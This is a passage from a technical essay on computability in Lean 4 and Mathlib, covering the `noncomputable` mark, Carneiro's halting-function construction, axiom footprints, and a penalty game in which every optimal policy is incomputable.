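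Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer, confirmed this limitation in a reply to Uranus Testing (2021), *No support for code generation*. Lean's developers switched to a new compiler in June 2025 (Zwarich, 2025, *New compiler has been enabled*), but the limitation remained. Two months later, Ash (2025), in *Work around for "Code generator support for recursors"*, reported that Lean 4.22 had rejected a program because of a recursor that its author had not written. Lean had introduced the recursor while expanding an abbreviation, which one developer considered a likely bug. Replacing the abbreviation with an ordinary definition avoided the error. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0, from September, the compiler still lacks support for `Bool.rec`, the recursor for the two truth values. In that release, the developers redefined "and", "or" and "not" through `Bool.rec`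 because the kernel evaluates it faster, and used `csimp` to direct the compiler to the old definitions.

In 2025 and 2026, Lean changed how it decides whether a definition needs the mark. Earlier versions of Lean 4 tried to compile the definition and required the mark if compilation failed, so the outcome could depend on the compiler's optimizations. Meiburg (2025), in *computable functions aren't closed under composition*, reported pairs of unmarked functions whose composition needed the mark. In the mathematical sense, the composition of two computable functions is always computable, because one can run the two programs one after the other. Zwarich described a trade-off between a smart check and a predictable one, and hoped to make the check independent of optimizations. The rule in version 4.29.0 favours predictability. The release notes for that version warn that some definitions may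 need the mark when they did not before.

### An unmarked function that no program computes

Roux (2024), in *non-computable non-non-computables?*, asked whether a definition without the mark can be incomputable. Carneiro answered with a few lines of code that define the halting function. The first definition imitates the axiom of choice:

```lean
import Mathlib.Computability.Halting

partial def choice {α} : Nonempty α → α := choice
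```

This function is supposed to take a proof that a type has an element and return an element, but it only calls itself. Lean would normally reject it because the recursion never ends, but the keyword `partial` turns off the termination check. Henrik Böving explained to Rossel (2021), in *Understanding partial*, that Lean turns a partial definition into a program that may recurse without limit and an *opaque* constant for use in proofs, whose value the kernel never unfolds.

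Lean requires only that the constant's type have an element. Without that condition, a partial function from numbers to the empty type would yield a contradiction. Here the condition holds because the argument of `choice` is a proof that `α` has an element. Carneiro showed that Lean sets the constant's value to `Classical.ofNonempty`, which comes from the real axiom of choice. The compiler never has to translate this value because it uses the looping program instead.

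The next definition uses `choice` to decide whether a program halts:

```lean
def haltingFunction (c : Nat.Partrec.Code) : Bool :=
  @decide (c.eval 0).Dom
    (choice (Classical.instNonemptyDecidable _))
```

`Nat.Partrec.Code` is Mathlib's type of programs, and `(c.eval 0).Dom` states that the program `c` halts on input 0. The function `decide` converts a statement into `true` or `false`, but it needs an element of the type `Decidable` for that statement. Such an element contains a proof of either the statement or its negation. The last line proves by excluded middle that an element exists, and `choice` returns one. Since `choice` counts as a function with code, the compiler accepts the definition without the `noncomputable` mark.

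The kernel doesn't know which element `choice` returns, but its type is enough. If `c` halts, nobody can have a proof that it doesn't, so the element must contain a proof that it halts, and `decide` returns `true`. If `c` runs forever, `decide` returns `false` for the same reason. So `haltingFunction` is provably the halting function for input 0, and the last lines of the example draw the consequence:

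```lean
theorem haltingFunction_not_computable :
    ¬Computable haltingFunction :=
  fun h => ComputablePred.halting_problem 0 ⟨_, h⟩
```

`Computable` is Mathlib's formal version of "some algorithm computes this function". The proof assumes that `haltingFunction` is computable, so halting on input 0 would be decidable, which contradicts Mathlib's theorem `halting_problem`.

When run, `haltingFunction` loops forever on every input, even `Code.zero`, a program that halts at once and for which Lean can prove that `haltingFunction` equals `true`. In nrs's discussion, Giacomo Stevanato objected that a function that loops forever can't be the halting function. But the theorem is about the mathematical function that the kernel checks. Classical logic guarantees that this function exists, so adding it to Lean creates no contradiction. The compiled program never returns an answer, so it can't return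 one that conflicts with the theorem.

The same trick removes the mark from the argmax agent:

```lean
def loopingAgent (v : Policy → ℝ) (hv : Continuous v) : Policy :=
  (choice (nonempty_subtype.2 (exists_best v hv))).1
```

`choice` takes a proof that a type has an element. Here, the elements of that type are policies, each paired with a proof that it is best. Lean can prove that `loopingAgent` is optimal, just as it can for `agent`, but a program that calls `loopingAgent` for an action never gets one. The rule in version 4.29.0, as stated, does not prevent this, because `choice` is neither an axiom nor a marked definition.

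In Tiwari's discussion, François Dorais took the idea further. Given any axiom `F : Nat → Nat`, he applied a partial `choice` to the type of numbers equal to `F x` to define an unmarked function `f`, then proved `f = F`. He concluded at first that this makes the mark meaningless. Carneiro disagreed, arguing that the mark still separates functions that have an implementation from those that don't. In Roux's discussion, he said that Lean could implement every axiom as an endless loop, but it reports an error because programmers would rather see a message than wait forever. Dorais suggested that Lean could block his construction by requiring `Inhabited` instead of `Nonempty` for partial definitions. The definition of `choice` would then fail because its argument doesn't provide a particular element.

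Roux had expected `partial` to spread to later definitions, as `noncomputable` does. Carneiro explained that it doesn't, because `partial` marks a definition as opaque to the kernel, and a definition that uses an opaque one need not be opaque itself.

### What the axiom footprint adds

`#print axioms` looks like a better test, since it reports choice even when the `noncomputable` mark is absent. For Carneiro's `choice` it lists `Classical.choice`, which Lean used to fill in the hidden value. A definition whose axiom list omits `Classical.choice` therefore can't have avoided the mark this way.

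A footprint that includes choice doesn't imply incomputability, though, as `nextOdd` showed. Spiegel (2025), in *minFac is computable but depends on choice*, asked about `Nat.minFac`, Mathlib's function for the smallest prime factor of a number. Its footprint includes choice, yet it runs, and for 9 it returns 3. Buzzard explained that only the proof that the search terminates uses axioms. He illustrated the point with a false axiom, along these lines:

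```lean
axiom belowNine (k : Nat) : k < 9
def a : {m : Nat // m < 9} := ⟨37, belowNine 37⟩
#eval a  -- 37
```

The type of `a` requires a number below 9 and a proof that it is below 9. The axiom `belowNine` supplies that proof for 37, the compiler discards the proof, and the program prints 37. A reader who sees `belowNine` in the footprint of `a` knows to distrust the proof, but its presence there doesn't determine whether `a` can run.

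A termination proof can use choice to obtain a number that the program never calculates. Miller wrote a function that takes a proof that some number has a property `p`, and tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one. To prove in Lean that the search stops, he used `Classical.choose` to name some number with the property, and showed that the distance to it shrinks at every step. The search is an algorithm, and it always ends if the existence proof is correct. Dorais pointed out that a constructive proof would also give a bound on the running time, whereas with a classical proof the only way to learn how long the search takes is to run it.

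Most theorems in Mathlib have all three of Lean's axioms in their footprint, so the footprint rarely helps to tell algorithms from other definitions. Dorais complained that Lean often uses choice where it isn't needed, and Miller considered `#print axioms` too conservative a test of whether a definition can run. In the slot-machine problem, for example, we can pair `rule` with a proof, built on Mathlib's real numbers, that no policy does better. The pair's footprint includes choice, as `agent`'s does, but the pair still compiles, and its first component is a program we can run.

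### What a reviewer can check

Deleting the `noncomputable` keyword from a definition produces an error message that names the dependency with no code. If that dependency is a recursor, rewriting the definition with `match` usually fixes the error. If it is a classical decision procedure or `Classical.choose`, an algorithm may or may not exist, and finding out requires a mathematical argument.

In a `noncomputable section`, Lean adds the mark itself to some definitions but not all, so the absence of the keyword in front of a definition means even less than elsewhere. In the discussion *lean#703 noncomputable!*, which Miller (2022) opened, Carneiro showed that `def foo := 1` still compiles in such a section and that `#eval` prints its value. Only the keyword on the definition itself forces Lean to skip compilation. A reader can test a definition with `#eval`, or move it out of the section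 and see whether Lean reports an error. Zwarich noted that these sections make it harder to trace why a definition lacks code, and wanted error messages that follow the dependency back to its source.

A definition that compiles may still run code unrelated to its mathematical content. The attribute `implemented_by` replaces a function's code with another program without requiring a proof that the two agree, whereas `csimp` requires a proved equation. If someone replaced the code of `strictAgent` with a program that always pulls B, running `strictAgent []` would give B, although Lean proves that it equals A. Code and proofs also treat an `opaque` definition differently, since the compiler uses its value but the kernel doesn't unfold it.

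Such a mismatch affects proofs by `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts the result as true, but not ordinary proofs, which never run compiled code. With the false implementation of `strictAgent`, the tactic could prove that the agent opens with B, which contradicts the proof that it opens with A. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore treats every such replacement as code that the user must trust. Up to version 4.28, the footprint of a proof by `native_decide` contained the general axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, it contains a separate axiom for each computation, so a reviewer can see which results the proof takes from the compiler.

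To confirm that an unmarked function is an algorithm, a reviewer has to check everything it uses for partial definitions, opaque definitions and replaced code. Carneiro noted that a short Lean program can search for the partial and opaque definitions automatically, and in September 2024 Dorais proposed a command for this, `#print opaques`, for the supplementary library Batteries. Tools such as `lean4checker`, which run stored proofs through the kernel again, can't do this job because the kernel doesn't check code. To keep a footprint free of choice, a project can combine `#print axioms` with `#guard_msgs`, which, as Lean's reference manual explains, reports an error if a later library update changes the list of axioms.

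For a finite problem, even a proof of computability is not very informative. Roux's question arose in the Equational Theories Project, whose participants determined which of about 4,700 algebraic equations imply which others. The answer is a table with some 22 million entries. Meiburg described the worry that someone could define the entries by, for example, whether a particular Turing machine (a mathematical model of a program) halts, and so avoid the project's work without Lean requiring the mark. A proof of computability would not rule this out, because a finite table is computable however its author defines it. Carneiro recommended publishing an explicit list of implications and non-implications, together with a proof that all the others follow from it. In the two-pull slot-machine problem, the equivalent is to write out the five-row table and prove it optimal.

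When a function has infinitely many inputs, as a policy does for an agent that pulls forever, nobody can write out all its values. A reviewer can instead ask for a Lean proof that the function satisfies `Computable`, a property that depends only on the function's values, not on how its author defined it.

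## Can the best policy be incomputable when the environment and the rewards are computable?

Yes, some decision problems have two actions, no randomness and rewards that a short program can calculate, but no program computes any of their best policies. The Lean definition of `agent` covers the example below, and whichever best policy `Classical.choose` returns there is incomputable.

### A penalty for matching a program

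All programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step $e$ the agent outputs a bit $b_e$, which must differ from the bit that program $e$ returns when given its own number $e$ as input. If program $e$ runs forever on that input, or returns something other than 0 or 1, either bit is allowed.

The environment can't check a bit immediately, because program $e$ may run for a very long time before it halts. It therefore spreads the checks over the whole game. List all pairs of natural numbers by the size of their sum:

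$$(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (0,2),\ (1,1),\ (2,0),\ (0,3),\ \ldots$$

At step $t$ the environment takes the pair $(e,k)$ at position $t$, counting from 0, and runs program $e$ on input $e$ for $k$ steps. The reward is $-1$ if the program halts at exactly the $k$-th step and returns $b_e$, and 0 otherwise. The pair $(e,k)$ never appears before step $e$, so the agent has already output $b_e$ when the environment checks it. A program halts at most once, so the agent receives at most one penalty for each bit.

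Suppose that program 0 returns 1 after two steps, program 1 runs forever, and program 2 returns 0 after one step. An agent that starts with the bits 1, 0, 0 gets a penalty at step 3, when the pair $(0,2)$ comes up, and another at step 8, when $(2,1)$ does. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the two penalties reduce the agent's total discounted reward by $0.8^3 + 0.8^8 \approx 0.68$. Starting with 0, 0, 1 avoids both. The agent can learn from the penalties which bits were wrong, but only after it has output them.

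The rewards are computable. To find the reward at step $t$, a program looks up one pair, runs one program for at most $t$ steps and compares the result with one of the agent's bits.

The total discounted reward is continuous, by the same bound as in the slot-machine problem. The example also fits the same Lean types if machine A stands for 1, machine B for 0, a green light for reward 0 and a red light for reward $-1$. The theorem `exists_best` therefore applies, and `agent` is a best policy.

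The best value is 0. No reward is positive, so no policy can do better. A policy that outputs 1 if program $e$ returns 0 on input $e$, and 0 otherwise, never matches a program's output and so never gets a penalty.

No computable policy reaches 0. If a policy is computable, then because the environment is too, there is a program that, on input $e$, simulates the game up to step $e$ and returns the agent's bit $b_e$. This program has some number $d$. On input $d$, it halts after some number $k$ of steps and returns $b_d$. When the pair $(d,k)$ comes up, the reward is $-1$ because program $d$ has returned exactly the agent's bit, so the policy's value is below 0.

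The proof uses only the bits that the agent outputs during the game, so the agent's actual behaviour is incomputable. Other policies can be incomputable only because of what they prescribe after histories that never occur.

Computable policies can get as close to 0 as one likes. Before choosing $b_e$, a program can run program $e$ for a million steps and output the opposite bit if it gets an answer. The only penalties left are for programs that take longer, and these arrive so late that they barely lower the total reward. So there is no best computable policy, just as there is no best time to act in Wyeth and Hutter's undiscounted example. The compactness proof works only because its policy space includes incomputable policies.

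### The tree behind the example

The example adapts a textbook construction, due to the logician Stephen Kleene, of an infinite computable tree with no computable path. A *tree* here is a set of finite bit strings that contains every initial part of each of its members. It is computable if a program can decide which strings belong to it. A *path* is an infinite sequence of bits whose finite initial parts all belong to the tree.

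Kleene's tree contains the string $b_0 b_1 \ldots b_{n-1}$ if no program $e < n$ returns $b_e$ on input $e$ within $n$ steps. Longer strings must pass more checks, so a string in the tree may have no long extensions there. The tree is infinite because the penalty-free policy described above supplies a string of every length. Every infinite tree of bit strings has an infinite path (weak König's lemma), so this tree has one. Its infinite paths are exactly the penalty-free sequences of bits.

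Any other infinite computable tree becomes a decision problem if the agent gets a reward of $-1$ at each step where its bits so far form a string outside the tree. The best policies are then those that follow a path through the tree.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses the same device, stated in terms of sets. Two disjoint sets are *recursively inseparable* if no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other. One such pair is the programs that return 0 on their own number and the programs that return anything else on theirs. No program can compute either set, but a program can compute finite stages of both. At stage $n$, a number $i \le n$ is included if program $i$ has halted within $n - i$ steps. In the penalty game, the steps at which a best policy outputs 1 form a set that separates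 the programs returning 0 from those returning 1.

### How incomputable must a best policy be?

A program with an *oracle* for the halting problem, an imaginary table of which programs halt on which inputs, could play the penalty game perfectly. At step $e$ it would look up whether program $e$ halts on input $e$. If so, it would run program $e$ on that input and output a bit that differs from the result. If not, it would output 0.

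An oracle for the halting problem is enough to compute a best policy for every decision problem with finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and probabilities, rewards and discounted sums that a program can calculate to any accuracy. (AIXI's environment lies outside this class, because programs can approximate its probabilities only from below.) Suppose there are two actions, so that policies are sequences of bits. The first bits of a policy determine its value up to a small error, so a program can calculate the best attainable value to any accuracy by comparing finitely many beginnings. It can discard a beginning once it has established that even the best continuation falls short of that value. The strings of each length $n$ that have no beginning discarded within $n$ steps form a tree, and the infinite paths through this tree are exactly the best policies.

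To follow a path, a program with the oracle must determine at each point whether infinitely many strings in the tree continue the path with 0. This is a halting question, because an ordinary program can search for a length at which no such strings are left, and the search halts only if it finds one. If the search would run forever, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

The *low basis theorem*, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, gives a sharper bound. Every infinite computable tree has a path $P$ that is *low*, meaning that the halting problem for programs that may consult $P$ is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Programs that consult a low path can't decide the ordinary halting problem. If they could, they would be at least as powerful as programs with a halting oracle, and Turing's diagonal argument shows that the halting problem for programs with a halting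 oracle is strictly harder than the ordinary one. So some best policies in the penalty game are incomputable but too weak to decide which programs halt.

The proof goes through all programs $k$ that may read a path, and shrinks the tree as it goes. For each $k$, it considers the strings in the current tree on which program $k$, with input $k$, is still running after as many steps as the string has bits. If there are infinitely many, they form an infinite tree on whose paths program $k$ never halts, and the proof continues with that tree. If there are only finitely many, program $k$ halts on every path of the current tree, and the proof leaves the tree unchanged. The halting oracle can decide which case applies. For each bit, some program halts exactly when that bit is 1, so only one path survives all the rounds. The oracle's answers also determine which programs halt when they read that path.

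No best policy in the penalty game can be much weaker than this, because its bits are enough to solve every other problem in the class. Given any infinite computable tree and a string $\sigma$ with infinitely many extensions in it, we can write a program that ignores its input and searches for a length at which the tree has extensions of $\sigma$ followed by one bit but none of $\sigma$ followed by the other. The program returns the bit with no extensions, or searches forever if there is no such length. If $e$ is the program's number, $b_e$ differs from any bit the program returns, so $\sigma$ followed by $b_e$ still has infinitely many extensions. Repeating this step produces an infinite path through the tree.

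An example from arithmetic shows how strong this result is. Let each string of length $n$ label the first $n$ sentences of arithmetic true or false, and let the tree contain the strings for which an $n$-step search finds no contradiction between the labels and Peano's axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the tree is infinite, and any infinite path through it labels every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting them. By J. Barkley Rosser's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can compute such a path on its own, but a program with access to the bits of a best policy in the penalty game can.

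### Why there must be ties

If a computable tree has only one path, a program can find it. At each point on the path, one of the two possible next bits leads to only finitely many strings in the tree, since otherwise there would be a second path. The program can therefore examine longer and longer strings until one side has none left, and then take the other bit. So if a decision problem of the kind just described has a unique best policy, that policy is computable.

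The same search finds any best policy that has no other best policies arbitrarily close to it. The program only needs to be given enough of the beginning of that policy to rule out the others. By a theorem of Georg Cantor and Ivar Bendixson, every nonempty countable closed set of bit sequences contains such an isolated member. So if all the best policies are incomputable, there are uncountably many of them. In a deterministic environment, the argument also applies to the sequences of actions that the best policies produce. In the penalty game there are uncountably many of these sequences, because infinitely many programs never halt on their own number and the agent is free to output either bit for each one.

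A tiny bonus can remove the ties and make the best policy computable. Suppose the agent also receives 0.01 whenever it outputs 1, and let $\gamma = 0.8$. If program $e$ halts after $k$ steps, a penalty for the bit $b_e$ arrives $(e+k)(e+k+1)/2$ steps after the agent outputs it. For $e + k \ge 6$ the delay is at least 21 steps, so the discounted penalty is at most $0.8^{21} \approx 0.0092$, less than the bonus. For $e + k \le 5$ the delay is at most 15 steps, so the discounted penalty is at least 0.035, more than the bonus. The best policy is therefore to run program $e$ for $5 - e$ steps, output 0 if it has returned 1 by then, and otherwise output 1. From step 6 onwards the agent always outputs 1. A smaller bonus would require longer runs, but finitely many steps are enough for any positive bonus that a program can calculate as a fraction.

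The tie-breaking rule from the discussion of `Classical.choose` leaves the rewards unchanged and selects, among the best policies, the one that prefers machine A, here the bit 1, as early as possible. In the penalty game this policy outputs 1 unless program $e$ returns 1 on input $e$. A program with access to the policy's bits could determine which programs return 1 on their own number, and from that it could decide the halting problem. This makes the policy more powerful than some of the others that tie with it.

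### Games with computable rules

The first result of this kind concerns a three-move game that Michael Rabin described in 1957. Player I names an integer $i$, player II hears it and names an integer $j$, and player I then names an integer $k$. Player I wins if $g(k) = i + j$, where $g$ is a fixed computable function, and otherwise player II wins. In a review, Suppes (1958) gives the exact hypothesis, which is that the set $G$ of values of $g$ must be *simple*. This means that a program can list $G$, infinitely many numbers lie outside $G$, and no program can list an infinite set of numbers that all lie outside $G$.

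Player II can always win, because for every $i$ there is some $j$ for which $i + j$ lies outside $G$. Player I therefore has no winning strategy. Suppose a program computed a winning reply $f(i)$ for every $i$. Then another program could list the numbers $i + f(i)$, which all lie outside $G$. There are infinitely many of them, because $i$ can be arbitrarily large. This contradicts the simplicity of $G$, so player II has no computable winning strategy. Suppes reports that Rabin also showed that if player II uses the same computable strategy in every game, player I can discover how to beat it after finitely many games.

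In Rabin's game, player I searches for a number that exposes a bad reply. In the penalty game, the environment does this search, one pair at a time, so the agent needs no opponent. Rabin's players also choose among infinitely many numbers, which can make winning strategies far more complex, as Blass (1972) found for infinite games in which two players take turns naming natural numbers. If the rules are computable, there is always a winning strategy in the *hyperarithmetical* hierarchy, which starts from the computable sets and repeats the step from an oracle to its halting problem, even infinitely often. But no single level of that hierarchy is enough for all such games. A single halting oracle is enough for an agent's best policy when there are finitely many actions and percepts.

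Infinitely repeated games are closer to the penalty game. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, and a best reply is a best policy. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that for a large class of discounted repeated games, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. The class includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector with 0 for the other player.

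A best reply exists in all these games because discounting makes the payoff continuous. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Nachbar and Zame's theorem covers two-player games that share the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where rational players earn less than they would if both were forced to act irrationally. The strategies also form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that after any history, neither player could gain by deviating. So the program that has no computable best reply is itself a sensible one to use. Nachbar and Zame conjectured that their conditions on the game are sufficient but not necessary.

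Ties are harder to arrange in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the penalty game. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so the opponent's later moves have to make up exactly what a player loses by cooperating. This must happen often enough to leave uncountably many best replies, since otherwise at least one best reply would be computable.

For payoffs counted as a long-run average instead of a discounted sum, Dargaj and Simonsen found that the opponent has a computable strategy to which the player has a best reply, but no computable one, if and only if the highest payoff the player could get in one round exceeds the player's *minmax* payoff. The minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the opponent can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the highest payoff is 5 and the minmax payoff is 1. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the two are equal because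 every move has a reply that wins, so a program can answer any computable strategy perfectly by calculating the opponent's next move and playing whatever beats it.

A single penalty has no effect on a long-run average, so Dargaj and Simonsen's opponents punish deviations in whole phases of play. Using a long-run average also changes how much a computable player loses. Dargaj and Simonsen report that Fortnow and Whang found a polynomial-time strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma against which every computable reply falls short of the optimum by more than any fixed margin one could guarantee. The penalty game, which discounts payoffs, has no such gap.

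All these results assume that the opponent's strategy is computable. A player who is unsure of the opponent's strategy may face an incomputable environment even if every strategy the player considers is computable. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers a player who gives some probability to every computable strategy. No program can compute such a belief, because no program can list programs for all the computable strategies without including some that fail to return a move. In repeated Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, no computable strategy is a best reply to this belief. For any computable strategy, another computable strategy beats it in every round. A player with this belief would learn to predict the losses and could then do better by switching strategies. This argument doesn't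 depend on ties, as it would have to in a computable environment.

### One problem or many problems

Each problem can have a computable best policy even when no single algorithm finds one for every problem. Take a program $p$ and two options, A and B. If $p$ halts on input $p$ after $k$ steps and returns 0, the reward is $2^{-k}$ for A and 0 for B. If it returns 1, the rewards are swapped. In every other case, both rewards are 0. Both are computable real numbers, since running $p$ for $n$ steps determines each to within $2^{-n}$.

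For each $p$, either "choose A" or "choose B" is a best policy, and both are one-line programs. But no single algorithm returns a best option for every input $p$. If $F$ were such an algorithm, we could write a program $q$ that, on input $p$, returns 1 if $F(p)$ is A and 0 if $F(p)$ is B. If $F(q)$ is A, then $q$ returns 1 on input $q$, so B has the higher reward. If $F(q)$ is B, then $q$ returns 0, so A has the higher reward. Either way, $F$ returns the worse option for $q$. These problems therefore lack *uniform computability*, which requires one algorithm that takes a description of any of the problems and returns its solution.

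An algorithm that receives only approximations to the two payoffs fails for a simpler reason. If both options pay exactly 0, it must choose one, say A, after reading finitely many approximations, the best of them accurate to within $2^{-n}$. If B instead pays more than 0 by an amount too small to detect at that accuracy, the algorithm can receive the same approximations and will wrongly choose A again. Waiting until one payoff is visibly larger doesn't help, because the wait never ends if the payoffs are equal.

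In the slot-machine problem with endless pulls, opening with A is best if $\gamma \ge 0.4$ and opening with B is best if $\gamma \le 0.4$. For each value of $\gamma$ there is a program that plays optimally, but no single program can find a best first pull for every $\gamma$ from approximations to it. If the problem gives $\gamma$ as a fraction, one program is enough, because it can compare $\gamma$ with 0.4 exactly. Whether a family of problems is uniformly computable therefore depends on how one describes its members.

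The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* points out that no algorithm can choose the correct answer in every case of an undecidable problem. This incomputability concerns the whole collection of cases, since a one-line program answers any single yes-or-no case. It is easy to confuse with the incomputability of a single best policy.

Nachbar and Zame's work grew out of the same distinction. Earlier researchers had modelled players as finite automata, programs with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find the reply from the strategy. A Turing machine, whose memory is unlimited, can find it. Nachbar and Zame asked whether the difficulty would go away if the players were Turing machines. It gets worse, because some strategies that a Turing machine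 can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play.

A procedure can fail to be optimal across a set of problems for reasons unrelated to computability. Nachbar describes a model by Ken Binmore in which each player is a decision procedure that reads a description of the opponent's procedure and then picks a move. No procedure, computable or not, does as well as possible against every opponent in Matching Pennies. If one did, two copies of it would play best replies to each other, but no two definite moves in Matching Pennies are best replies to each other.

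The penalty game combines infinitely many two-option choices into one problem. At step $e$ the agent faces the choice for program $e$. Each choice, taken alone, has a computable answer, but a computable best policy would have to answer all of them, and no single algorithm can do that. If only finitely many histories matter in a problem, its best policy is computable because a finite table can store it, although a family of such problems may still have no one algorithm that solves them all.

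## How can one state and prove in Mathlib that the agent is or is not computable?

Mathlib's predicate `Computable` holds of a function exactly when some program computes it. One can apply it to a single policy and prove in Lean, for example, that no best policy in the penalty game is computable. To apply it to a function that turns utility functions into policies, one must first replace the utility functions with programs that describe them, because `Computable` requires inputs and outputs that natural numbers can encode.

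### From recursive functions to `Computable`

In *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, Carneiro (2019) based Mathlib's computability library on Kleene's recursive functions because proofs about Turing machines need long and tedious encodings. Every basic program takes one natural number and returns one. A pairing function encodes two numbers as one, with $\langle a,b\rangle$ equal to $b^2+a$ if $a<b$ and $a^2+a+b$ otherwise. For example, $\langle 2,3\rangle = 11$.

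Since a program may run forever, Mathlib works with *partial functions*, written `ℕ →. ℕ`. The value of a partial function at an input consists of the statement that the function is defined there and a rule that turns any proof of that statement into the result. The definition doesn't require an algorithm that decides whether the statement is true.

The class `Nat.Partrec` contains the partial functions that one can build with eight constructors:

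| constructor | resulting function |
|---|---|
| `zero` | $n \mapsto 0$ |
| `succ` | $n \mapsto n+1$ |
| `left` | $\langle a,b\rangle \mapsto a$ |
| `right` | $\langle a,b\rangle \mapsto b$ |
| `pair` | $n \mapsto \langle f(n), g(n)\rangle$ |
| `comp` | $n \mapsto f(g(n))$ |
| `prec` | the $h$ with $h(a,0)=f(a)$ and $h(a,n+1)=g(a,n,h(a,n))$ |
| `rfind` | $a \mapsto$ the least $n$ with $f(a,n)=0$ |

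Only `rfind` can make a partial function out of total ones. It searches forever when applied to `succ`, because no successor is 0. The functions one can build without `rfind` are the *primitive recursive* ones.

`Nat.Partrec f` is a statement, so its proofs carry no data. Mathlib represents programs as data with the type `Nat.Partrec.Code`, which has one constructor for each row of the table. (Its search constructor, `rfind'`, starts from a given number instead of 0.) The function `eval` runs a code on an input. The theorem `exists_code`, in Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions*, states that a function is partial recursive if and only if it equals `c.eval` for some code `c`.

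Carneiro's numbering assigns each natural number to exactly one code. It numbers `zero`, `succ`, `left` and `right` from 0 to 3, and if a code has number $c$, then `rfind'` applied to it has number $4c+7$. Program 11 is therefore `rfind'` applied to `succ`, and this program never halts.

A second evaluator, `evaln k c n`, always terminates. It stops without a result if the computation encounters a number `k` or larger. Raising `k` never loses a result, and for every computation that halts, some `k` is large enough to produce the result. `evaln` is primitive recursive, and it can replace "run the program for `k` steps" in formal proofs.

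Mathlib extends these definitions from numbers to other types with the class `Primcodable`. A type belongs to this class if it has a function `encode` to the natural numbers with a partial inverse `decode`, and if decoding a number and re-encoding the result is primitive recursive. Mathlib's *The primitive recursive functions* explains that the second condition stops an author from hiding information in the set of numbers that serve as codes. A partial function between two such types satisfies `Partrec` if the corresponding function on codes satisfies `Nat.Partrec`. A total function satisfies `Computable` if it satisfies `Partrec` when regarded as a partial function.

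For yes-or-no properties, Mathlib has `ComputablePred`, which requires a computable function that returns the answer. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* uses it to state the halting theorem, `halting_problem`. For every number `n`, the property `(c.eval n).Dom`, that a code `c` halts on input `n`, is not a `ComputablePred`. Because the theorem is about codes rather than their numbers, SnO2WMaN (2025), in *ComputablePred from Nat to α*, could not apply it directly when deriving Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from an undecidable set of numbers. The post asked for lemmas to transfer the result from codes to numbers.

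The definitions still follow Carneiro's design, although Mathlib's maintainers have moved some of them. By June 2026 `ComputablePred` had its own file, *Computable and Recursively Enumerable Predicates*, which also contains a newer theorem, `Computable.find`. By this theorem, if a program can test whether a number $n$ suits an input $x$, and every $x$ has a suitable $n$, then the function that returns the least suitable $n$ is computable.

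Morrison points out in *General recursive equals Turing computable* that Mathlib also has a predicate for functions that Turing machines compute, but no theorem connecting it with `Computable`. The equivalence is a classical result that has no full proof in Mathlib yet.

### What one can ask about a policy

A policy in the slot-machine problem takes a list of pairs of a machine and a light, and returns a machine. Mathlib already has codings for truth values, pairs and lists, so it is enough to translate the two small types into truth values:

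```lean
def machineEquiv : Machine ≃ Bool where
  toFun := fun | .A => true | .B => false
  invFun := fun | true => .A | false => .B
  left_inv := fun m => by cases m <;> rfl
  right_inv := fun b => by cases b <;> rfl

instance : Primcodable Machine := Primcodable.ofEquiv Bool machineEquiv
```

`Light` gets its coding in the same way, with green as `true`. Lean then derives the coding of histories automatically. One pull of A with a green light has the code 13, two such pulls have 173, and three have 29,933. Each further pull roughly squares the code. Carneiro notes that the coding of lists is poor for studying running times, but it does not affect whether a program exists.

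`Computable p` is now a well-formed statement for every `p : Policy`. It holds for `rule`, the policy that tries A once and keeps to it if the light is green. A program can compute `rule` by going through the history from the last pull to the first, starting with A as its answer. It sets the answer to A at each pull of A with green, sets it to B at each pull of A with red, and leaves it unchanged at each pull of B. Mathlib's theorems about recursion on lists show that such a loop is computable.

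Lean rejects `Computable agentOr` as ill-formed, so the statement is neither true nor false. The input of `agentOr` is a utility function, and Lean finds no coding for the type `Policy → ℝ`. No coding can exist, because `encode` would have to give a different natural number to each utility function, and there are uncountably many of them. The same applies to the type `Policy` as an output and to a discount weight `γ : ℝ` as an input.

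Whether a function is `Computable` in Mathlib depends on the coding as well as the function. Suppose a policy `p` pulls A after infinitely many histories and B after infinitely many others. The histories where `p` pulls A can be coded as even numbers and the rest as odd numbers, with every natural number used exactly once. This coding passes Mathlib's test, because decoding any number and encoding the result gives the same number back. Under it `p` is `Computable`, however complicated it is, since a program only has to check whether the code is even. Carneiro warns of the same trick with halting and non-halting Turing machines. A reviewer should therefore check that a statement uses Mathlib's own codings.

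Whether one can prove the agent computable also depends on how the agent is defined. For the slot machines with $\gamma = 0.8$, one can prove in Lean that `strictAgent = rule`, so `strictAgent` is `Computable`. For the ordinary `agent`, one can prove neither `Computable` nor its negation, provided that Carneiro's models of Lean carry over to the current version. A best policy never opens by pulling B, so it may do anything after that pull. `Classical.choice` returns `rule` in one model, and in another it returns a best policy that, after an opening pull of B, follows a table of which programs halt. One can still prove in Lean that `agent` agrees with the computable policy `rule` on every history that `agent` can bring about.

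### The penalty game in Lean

In the penalty game, the agent loses a point whenever its bit for program $e$ turns out to equal the program's output on input $e$. The following definitions write it with Mathlib's codes, using machine A for the bit 1 and B for 0:

```lean
open Nat.Partrec.Code (evaln)
abbrev Prog := Nat.Partrec.Code

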